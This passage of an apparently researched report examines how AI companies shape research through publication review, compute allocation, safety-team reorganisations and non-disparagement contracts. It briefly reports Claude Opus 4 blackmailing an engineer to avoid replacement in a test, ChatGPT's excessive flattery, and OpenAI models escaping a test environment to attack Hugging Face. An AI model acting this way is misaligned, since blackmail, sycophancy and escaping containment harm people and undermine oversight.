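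Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google tested a questionnaire to identify risky projects and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean also pointed out that Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three softened papers that reporters heard about would be a small share of that number, but there may have been others.

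### The chip-design dispute

In Satrajit Chatterjee's case, Google said a paper was not good enough to publish. In June 2021 a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, both then at Google, published a paper in Nature on designing computer chips with AI. One step in chip design is placing the large components, such as blocks of memory, so that the wires between them stay short and uncrowded. The team trained a model to place these components one at a time and rewarded it for good layouts. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

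Chatterjee, another Google researcher, doubted this. Google let him and several colleagues examine the claims and write a paper. It argued that the Nature team had compared its method with weak alternatives, and that older techniques did better. These included simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the layout. A company committee refused to let them publish the paper. Some of the authors wanted to take the matter to Google's chief executive and its parent company's board, and Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, The New York Times reported that May.

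Ghahramani told the newspaper that Google had vetted the Nature paper and stood by it, and that the rebuttal "did not meet our standards for publication". Google said it had fired Chatterjee for cause. Goldie said Chatterjee had tried to take over her project in 2019 and had spread misinformation about it after she and Mirhoseini turned him down. Chatterjee sued, saying Google had fired him for objecting to the suppression of the findings.

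A draft of the rebuttal leaked in 2022, so other engineers could judge it. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt Google's method as best it could, and found that simulated annealing and a commercial design program usually did better than the rebuilt version. Google's researchers objected that the San Diego team had not first trained the model on earlier chips, and had used far less computing power. Nature investigated and published an addendum to the original paper in September 2024, without retracting it.

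Specialists still disagree about who was right. Google's reviewers may have found real faults in the rebuttal. But the company was judging a challenge to a result it had advertised and used in its own chips, and it prevented the usual remedy of publishing both papers and letting outsiders argue. The later San Diego work at least showed that competent engineers outside the company shared Chatterjee's doubts.

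### OpenAI

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because nobody has published a blocked or softened draft. Miles Brundage, who led its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work), left partly because of the company's limits on publishing. He wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that it was hard for him "to publish on all the topics that are important to me" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

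Brundage did not name any finding that OpenAI had suppressed, and he had other reasons to leave. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported his view that people often dismiss warnings about AI from industry as hype. OpenAI was also breaking up his team and had already narrowed his job over the years. The company wished him well and offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept because it might compromise his independence. He was on good terms with OpenAI and knew its publication policies from the inside, so his account of the burden is credible. But it does not show whether reviewers were stricter with unfavourable findings, because a slow review of everything would have burdened him in the same way.

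In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported claims from four anonymous sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. He declined to comment to WIRED.

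Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But because it also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", and it should "build the solutions" as well as point out problems. The memo is the only company document in the case, and it is ambiguous. Kwon may only have meant that OpenAI should act on what its economists discover. The memo could also be read to mean that OpenAI should hold back research on a problem until it has a solution to offer, which could delay a study of job losses for a very long time.

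OpenAI's spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. His statement is about how much research the team does, and a team can grow while releasing fewer of its unwelcome results. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) nevertheless treated it as a denial. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. This arrangement somewhat supports Cunningham's complaint, but it does not prove that anybody blocked a study.

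OpenAI had published on the subject before. In 2023 its researchers and a co-author from the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. More recently, its economic team reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Testing the claim of a shift would require knowing what else the team studied in between. OpenAI has since started a programme for visiting economists, who might eventually be able to provide that information.

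### Findings that companies did publish

AI companies also publish results that make them look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test with a fictional scenario in which its Claude Opus 4 model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, noted that Anthropic had also documented people using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run political bot networks.

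OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although some of its testers had felt that something was off. In October it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. These findings are commercially awkward for Anthropic because it sells AI to programmers.

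These cases show that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable. They are weaker evidence that companies treat good and bad news alike, because some of the disclosures also benefited the company. Users were already mocking the flattery online. OpenAI released its suicide figures while defending a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and said at the same time that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by at least 65%. A frightening test result can also support Anthropic's argument that AI needs careful developers and regulation. Dario Amodei often warns publicly that AI could take over much white-collar work, and eWeek contrasted these warnings with OpenAI's alleged caution. The same finding about jobs might therefore be unwelcome at one company and useful at another.

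The coding experiment is harder to explain away. Anthropic's researchers seem to have published it because they thought it was important, and the company let them.

### What selective publication does to the record

Suppose a company finishes 20 studies of its products, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. It releases nine of the favourable studies (90%) and four of the unfavourable ones (40%). Readers see 13 studies, of which 31% are unfavourable, when the true share is 50%. Nobody has lied, and the company can cite the four unfavourable studies as evidence of its openness.

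The distortion depends on the ratio between the two release rates. If *u* is the true share of unfavourable studies, and the company releases a fraction *a* of those and *b* of the favourable ones, then unfavourable studies make up *ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*) of what readers see. Here *b* is 2.25 times *a*, so if half the studies are unfavourable, readers see nine favourable studies for every four unfavourable ones, an unfavourable share of 31%. If the company released only a tenth as many of each, 9% of favourable studies and 4% of unfavourable ones, readers would see far fewer papers but the unfavourable share would still be 31%. For the same reason, a delay such as DeepMind's embargo hides work without biasing the record, as long as it applies equally to favourable and unfavourable findings.

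Softened wording makes the problem worse. If reviewers rewrote two of the four unfavourable papers to sound neutral, as Google's reviewers did with the recommendation paper, only two of the 13 (15%) would still look unfavourable.

Readers cannot work out from the published papers alone how many unfavourable findings a company has held back. A second company might have finished only 13 studies, four of them unfavourable, and released them all. Its public record would match the first company's exactly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives a real example, a study by Facebook employees in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. The critique could point to no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. It considered the bans unlikely to be the first measure Facebook had tried, but could not check.

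Researchers can also tilt results before any reviewer sees them, through the standard they use for calling an effect real. The same critique compares two standards in research on Meta's platforms. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, the researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. Research with outside academics on the 2020 American election, which looked for possible harms, used a stricter standard that corrected for testing many things at once. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which was significant before the correction but not after it. The correction was good statistical practice, but the result would have counted as an effect on voting under the well-being study's looser standard.

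### What the counts of published papers show

The most relevant count is by Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user). To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each one among institutions by their share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

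After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with the high-risk areas. The gap varied a good deal by subject:

| Subject | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | University papers | Share of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medical use | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
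| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect what happens after they release a product, and blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks. The figures support a milder conclusion. Companies wrote proportionally much less than universities about misinformation and medicine, about as much about persuasion and related behaviour, and twice as much about hallucinations and coding errors, which matter to paying customers. They also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with the universities' 12%. Most of that work was on making models behave as intended and on testing them. Only the universities gave much attention to bias, which had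 been the Google Ethical AI team's subject.

The method also does not capture everything companies disclose. It leaves out system cards, where Anthropic and OpenAI report many of their most unflattering test results. A keyword search will miss a paper on a listed risk if the abstract uses different words. The data stop before the disclosures of May 2025 and later.

The other large count, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, from December 2025, covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identifies industry-funded papers from their acknowledgements, where researchers thank their funders. This probably misses many papers by company employees, who have little reason to thank their employer for a grant. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded about 10% of the papers. Of those, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other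 funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

This study suggests why selective publication would matter. If other scientists rely heavily on company-funded papers, any bias in what companies release will spread into work that no company reviewed. The study does not measure suppression, and its data end before most of the recent restrictions.

Neither count shows what companies held back. Strauss and colleagues counted papers by subject, so a company paper on misinformation is included whether it makes the product look good or bad. The eight company papers on misinformation could be all that the companies' researchers wrote, or they could have written 30 and had the rest held back. Companies may also have avoided the subject altogether. In documents they gave to Congress, four Meta employees alleged that company lawyers, to avoid trouble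 with regulators, had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

No regulator keeps a file on the studies that AI companies carry out, so their publications cannot be checked against one, as drug companies' publications have been. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration and submit the results, including bad ones. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the agency, and his colleagues compared its files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, the companies had published three as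 negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and had left 22 unpublished. Doctors who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% positive.

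## Who decides what a researcher works on?

By the time a researcher submits a paper for publication review, the company has already decided how much computing power to give the project, who could join it and which models they could use. It can prevent a study through these decisions without refusing permission for it.

### What a project needs

Computing power, or compute, is usually the scarcest resource, because experiments on large models run on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips called GPUs and every team wants more of them. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, described a compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter, plus "flex" compute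 for projects that come up between reviews.

Executives also decide which teams may hire and which team each person works on. A team of three can lose its main project when executives move one engineer to a product launch. Performance reviews influence researchers' choices more slowly. Since 2022 Google has rated its employees on a scale from "not enough impact" to "transformative impact", and someone who spends six months on a question without getting a result has little to show at review time. A researcher who wants to study the company's newest model before release also needs access to it, and the people training the model may be slow to give it.

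A hypothetical researcher suspects that her company's next model hides its mistakes from users during long programming tasks. Her manager likes the idea and gives her two weeks for a pilot on a small model. The small model rarely gets far enough into such tasks to test her suspicion, so she needs the large one. She asks for 200 chips for six weeks, or about 200,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $500,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The quarterly budget is already allocated, and the team finishing the model wants the same chips. The engineer she hoped to work with has a product deadline. By the next quarterly budget, the company has released the model, her performance review is a month away, and her manager suggests a project more certain to produce a result.

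A company can stop a study without forbidding it, by not giving the researcher the chips she needs. Each such decision may be sensible, since chips that go to her can't go to anyone else, but the effect is the same as a ban. Refusing chips also leaves less evidence than blocking a paper, because there is no draft to leak, only a few messages and a missing budget line. Most of what outsiders know about these refusals therefore comes from people who were angry enough to resign.

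She can still shrink the experiment, repeat it on an open-weight model, or wait a quarter and ask again. She can also look for a senior colleague with compute to spare, or ask to join another team. Working on it at home is less promising, because California law lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time with their own equipment, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business. At an AI company, almost any AI research does. If none of this works, she can take the idea to another employer.

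### The Superalignment promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's main goal was to build an automated researcher, about as capable as a human one, that could help with the problem. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

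OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months later, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

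The promise was vague enough that OpenAI might not have broken its literal terms. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 and still met those terms. The promise also used OpenAI's July 2023 compute as its baseline, and the company was buying chips quickly. If its total compute had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total in the second year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

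In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, to imitate humans supervising a machine that knows more than they do. But according to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote when he left that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

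Kahn's sources gave different but compatible accounts of when the team's compute shortage began. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. Five others said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share of compute, which suggests that the public promise had little effect by itself.

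OpenAI presented the dissolution as a restructuring. It said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm rather than "keep them cloistered", as Holmes puts it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work needed a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. That summer Altman described the 20% pledge as a commitment to safety efforts across the company. The new wording could cover routine tests of the next ChatGPT model, so OpenAI could meet the pledge without funding any of the long-term research the original team was set up to do.

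About 25 people had to find new places at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to 16 that year. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that people were "individually giving up", but that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo was by then a critic of the company, though he could name many of those who had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

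### OpenAI turns toward ChatGPT

The dispute over resources later spread beyond safety. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini 3 was winning praise and Anthropic was gaining business customers, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. OpenAI wound down several projects that did not involve language models, and the teams behind its video generator Sora and its image generator DALL-E were short of resources, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026) reported that teams working on autonomous agents also struggled to get compute.

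The most senior researcher to leave over this was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had spent nearly seven years at OpenAI and led the team behind its reasoning models. He wanted to work on continuous learning, which would let a model absorb new information without forgetting what it already knew. Today's models mostly learn during training and then stay fixed. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

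Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, telling his team he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*). In a later podcast interview, he said he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought was no longer possible at a company where measures like user growth come first (summarised in The Decoder, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*).

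Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up "the majority of our compute and investment", with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He also argued that releasing products improves the science by giving researchers faster feedback.

Chen may well be right about the total. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development rather than on running models for customers. But the total does not show who chose the research. If 300 bottom-up projects shared 5% of a company's compute equally, each would get about one six-thousandth of the company's total. That would be enough for a pilot but not for an idea like Tworek's, which might require training large models in a new way. One person told The Irish Times that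 for anyone outside the central teams, getting resources "becomes increasingly political".

Several outlets reported this story in February 2026, but they relied mostly on one Financial Times investigation, so they don't confirm one another. Tworek's own statements are stronger evidence. His case is also less clearly about commerce than the headlines suggest. A chief scientist has to turn down some proposals from capable colleagues, and Pachocki may simply have thought this one was unpromising. University scientists have proposals rejected too, but a professor can take one to another funder without changing jobs.

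### Who runs the safety teams

OpenAI reorganised its safety research again in July 2026. Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

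A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The timing looked bad because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

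At OpenAI, separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. The company said they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody seems to have lost their job. Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. CTech also reported that OpenAI had earlier disbanded two related teams, for AGI readiness and mission alignment.

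A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about problems sooner and has a better chance of getting them fixed, but may end up answering to a manager with a release date to meet. Splitting the work by subject also makes some questions harder to take up. A study of whether a model could combine hacking with knowledge of pathogens would once have belonged to one team, but now two leaders probably have to agree to it.

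Google made a similar argument in 2024, when it moved its responsible-AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as the chief executive, Pichai, wrote to employees in *Building for our AI future*. But in August 2026 it moved a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically.

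Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the staff feared they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and would no longer know which questions to ask. They also feared for their independence. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company denied that its safety programmes would suffer and said that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

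Critics of OpenAI objected when its safety staff joined the teams that build its models. Staff at Google objected when safety researchers there moved away from the model builders and into the global affairs division. These complaints are consistent, because safety researchers need both early access to the model and a manager who loses nothing if their findings are bad. The global affairs division seems a poor choice on both counts, because it is further from the models and its job includes defending the company to governments. OpenAI's economists had a similar arrangement when their chief reported to the head of global affairs. The reports about Google date from around the time of the move, however, so they cover what staff feared but not whether any study was affected.

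The team's transfer was part of a wider integration of DeepMind with Google. That same month, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Pichai. Google said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer at the lab who said that when something at Google underperforms, the usual solution is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Other engineers thought the lab had neglected programming ability, which had since become a big focus. After such a shift, a researcher with a different specialty may find it harder to get chips, even with the same title and manager.

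### LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun's disagreement with Meta was about the direction of the field. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun has argued for years that this will never produce human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world works. He prefers "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens next. His versions predict an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, so they can leave out details like the movement of individual leaves.

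Meta let LeCun pursue this theory for a long time. While other teams built its Llama language models, his colleagues at FAIR worked on world models. In June 2025 they released one that had learned from more than a million hours of video and could plan simple movements for a robot arm. Few company scientists have had so much support for a theory that contradicted their employer's main product.

That summer, after a disappointing reception for Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of a data-labelling company, to run it. LeCun now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its next language models. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The Decoder described LeCun as still pushing for new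 directions in AI that autumn. He was also unhappy about FAIR's stricter publication rules.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded a company, AMI Labs, to continue the research. He said Meta would be a partner and thanked Zuckerberg for his support. He was blunter in a Financial Times interview in January 2026, calling language models a dead end for superintelligence. He said of Wang, "You don't tell a researcher what to do," and added that this certainly applied to a researcher like himself.

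Meta never forbade research on world models, and its preference for language models was easy to defend because they powered every leading chatbot and have kept improving quickly. But a company that funds only one approach takes a scientific risk, and the researchers best placed to warn it are the ones who lose resources. LeCun could raise money for his alternative because he was famous. Colleagues who shared his views and lost their jobs in October had a harder choice between finding another funder for world models and working on language models.

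### Protected time and open-ended groups

Some companies have given researchers time or money for their own ideas. When Google went public in 2004, its founders said they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and credited the practice with early versions of Google News and an advertising product. But Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive, later joked that it was really "120% time", because people did it on top of their normal jobs.

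Google Brain's website used to say that members of the team set their own research agenda, while the team as a whole kept a mixture of safe and risky projects. The Transformer was developed in this environment by a group that included several Brain researchers. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023, and the following year its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, concentrated all compute-intensive model building there. He gave Google Research a separate mandate for foundational work on computing systems (including quantum computers), algorithms, and applications to science and society. A scientist at Google Research may still have considerable freedom within those areas, but would have to move to DeepMind to build a large general-purpose model.

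Anthropic's fellowship programme, which began taking applications in late 2024, pays people from outside the company to do several months of safety research with a mentor and a compute budget, and expects them to produce something public. Fellows have a say in their project, but it must fit Anthropic's research priorities. They mostly use open-weight models or the same paid access as any customer. This makes it easier for them to publish than for many employees, but they can't study what only employees can see. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI, and applicants proposed their own projects.

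These arrangements show that companies will pay for research they did not plan. None of them guarantees anyone a share of the compute for large experiments.

### Do safety researchers have more latitude?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, probably have more choice of questions than most. Much of their work runs on small or open-weight models, so it needs fewer approvals, and product managers have little reason to interfere. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. The team said it would give the tool lower priority for scientific reasons. By publishing the results, it also told competitors that an approach many of them were using had underperformed.

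Safety researchers who need the newest models are in a weaker position. They often have more freedom to publish than colleagues who work on capabilities, especially at Anthropic, but they depend on other teams for models and chips, and their work seldom brings in revenue. OpenAI has broken up or rearranged its safety teams repeatedly since 2024. Companies neglect other work too, and Sora's developers and Tworek also ran short of resources. Distance from the main product seems to matter more than the subject. A researcher who makes ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests more reliably works close to that product and may get chips easily. Researchers who study machines that do not exist yet are working on a problem that no customer has, so they have to persuade executives to fund it.

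No frontier lab publishes a regular breakdown of compute by team, so nobody outside can check how large these differences are.

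## What do contracts forbid researchers to say?

A researcher who can't publish a finding, or can't get the chips to pursue it, may still want to tell people about their concerns. The contract they signed when they joined may forbid this, and so may any further agreement the company gives them when they leave.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and non-compete clauses

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to disclose the company's non-public information. Technology companies normally require every employee to sign one on their first day. At a frontier lab, it probably covers training methods, unreleased models, internal test results, customers' data and business plans. It usually has no fixed end date and applies to each fact for as long as that fact stays secret. Someone who left in 2022 may still have to keep a training trick secret if rivals haven't discovered it, but can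 talk freely about one that the company has since published.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the critic reveals no secret. It can cover true statements, whereas truth is normally a defence against a defamation claim. Some clauses end with the job, some run for a set number of years, and some last for life. Companies put them in employment contracts or in severance agreements, which offer a departing employee money in return for promises. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Some agreements forbid the signatory to reveal that the clause exists, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who stays silent has no complaints or has promised not to voice them.

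A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. It makes leaving harder, which gives employees more reason to avoid a quarrel with their employer, even though it doesn't restrict what they can say.

Suppose a company has announced the release date of a new model, and one of its researchers posts, "My company is releasing this model too soon." The post breaks a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement, because it only gives her opinion about a public fact. If she adds "because it failed two internal safety tests last week", she breaks both. If she posts only that the model failed two tests, she still breaks the confidentiality agreement, and the company might call that disparaging too. None of these posts breaks a non-compete clause. A month after resigning, she could safely post the first version if her non-disparagement clause ended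 with her job, but not if it lasts for life.

The version she could post if she had no non-disparagement clause is also the least persuasive. Readers have no reason to believe the release is premature unless she tells them about the tests, and the company can reply that she is mistaken without producing evidence. Most public argument about AI companies' contracts has focused on non-disparagement clauses, but confidentiality agreements probably keep more useful information from the public. They are also much easier to defend, since a company could hardly share its methods with staff who were free to pass them on.

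### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Employees who leave a company ordinarily keep their vested equity, which is pay they have already earned. A researcher who resigned one year into a four-year grant of $2 million would normally keep $500,000 of it, but at OpenAI she could have lost that equity if she refused to promise not to criticise the company.

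OpenAI's equity documents, which staff accepted as part of their pay, required anyone leaving to sign a general release within 60 days or forfeit their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and many companies ask for one. But the release OpenAI sent to people when they left also contained a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Staff who read the equity documents carefully when they joined would therefore not have learned about the ban.

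OpenAI also had leverage over former staff because they could sell their equity only in sales it organised, and the documents gave it wide discretion over who took part. Piper also reported that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign and pressured those who asked for more time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity at stake made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million. His refusal helped expose the arrangement, since people who had signed were not supposed to mention it.

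Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in its papers, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about it. Four days later, Vox published some of the documents. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers of the company that held staff equity, and those papers contained the provisions. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee about the 60-day requirement. Altman may have signed long legal papers without reading them closely, but his signature makes it harder to blame the clause on an overzealous junior lawyer.

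On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Those released could now say that they distrusted OpenAI, but they still had to keep its information confidential.

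This is one of the best-documented cases of a restriction at an AI company, because the documents became public and OpenAI admitted they were genuine. Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defence, because if the threat led people to sign and stay quiet, the company had no reason to carry it out. Nobody has published how many people signed, or how many would otherwise have spoken out.

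### Anthropic's severance agreements

That summer, after the OpenAI story, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that signatories could not reveal. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed one when he left Anthropic in 2022.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum in July 2024 that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company now thought this conflicted with its mission and had begun removing the terms in June. He said people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to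 vested equity.

The last point is an important difference from OpenAI, because severance pay is an extra that a leaver can turn down, while OpenAI's staff stood to lose money they had already earned. But the secrecy was similar, and as at OpenAI, it kept outsiders from knowing about the restrictions, in Nanda's case for two years.

Anthropic made a more formal commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The company promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must allow people to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

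This is a fairly strong promise about safety, but it does not cover every criticism. A former researcher could say that a model is dangerous, but one who objects to how the company treated a colleague, or to a contract with a particular customer, might have to argue that the complaint is about safety. The commitment is also part of a policy that Anthropic can revise and has revised several times, so the same words in an employment contract would protect researchers better.

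### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some of DeepMind's British staff had contracts that banned them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two current employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Wilkins noted that many staff had to sign the clause to get the job. They therefore agreed not to criticise Google over events that had not yet happened, whereas OpenAI's leavers could decide whether to sign after several years at the company.

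The clause became public because of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who joined DeepMind in May 2023. Her team looks for beneficial uses of AI, and she worked on using it to run electricity grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Liguori came to oppose Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. In late April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Sundar Pichai against the agreement.

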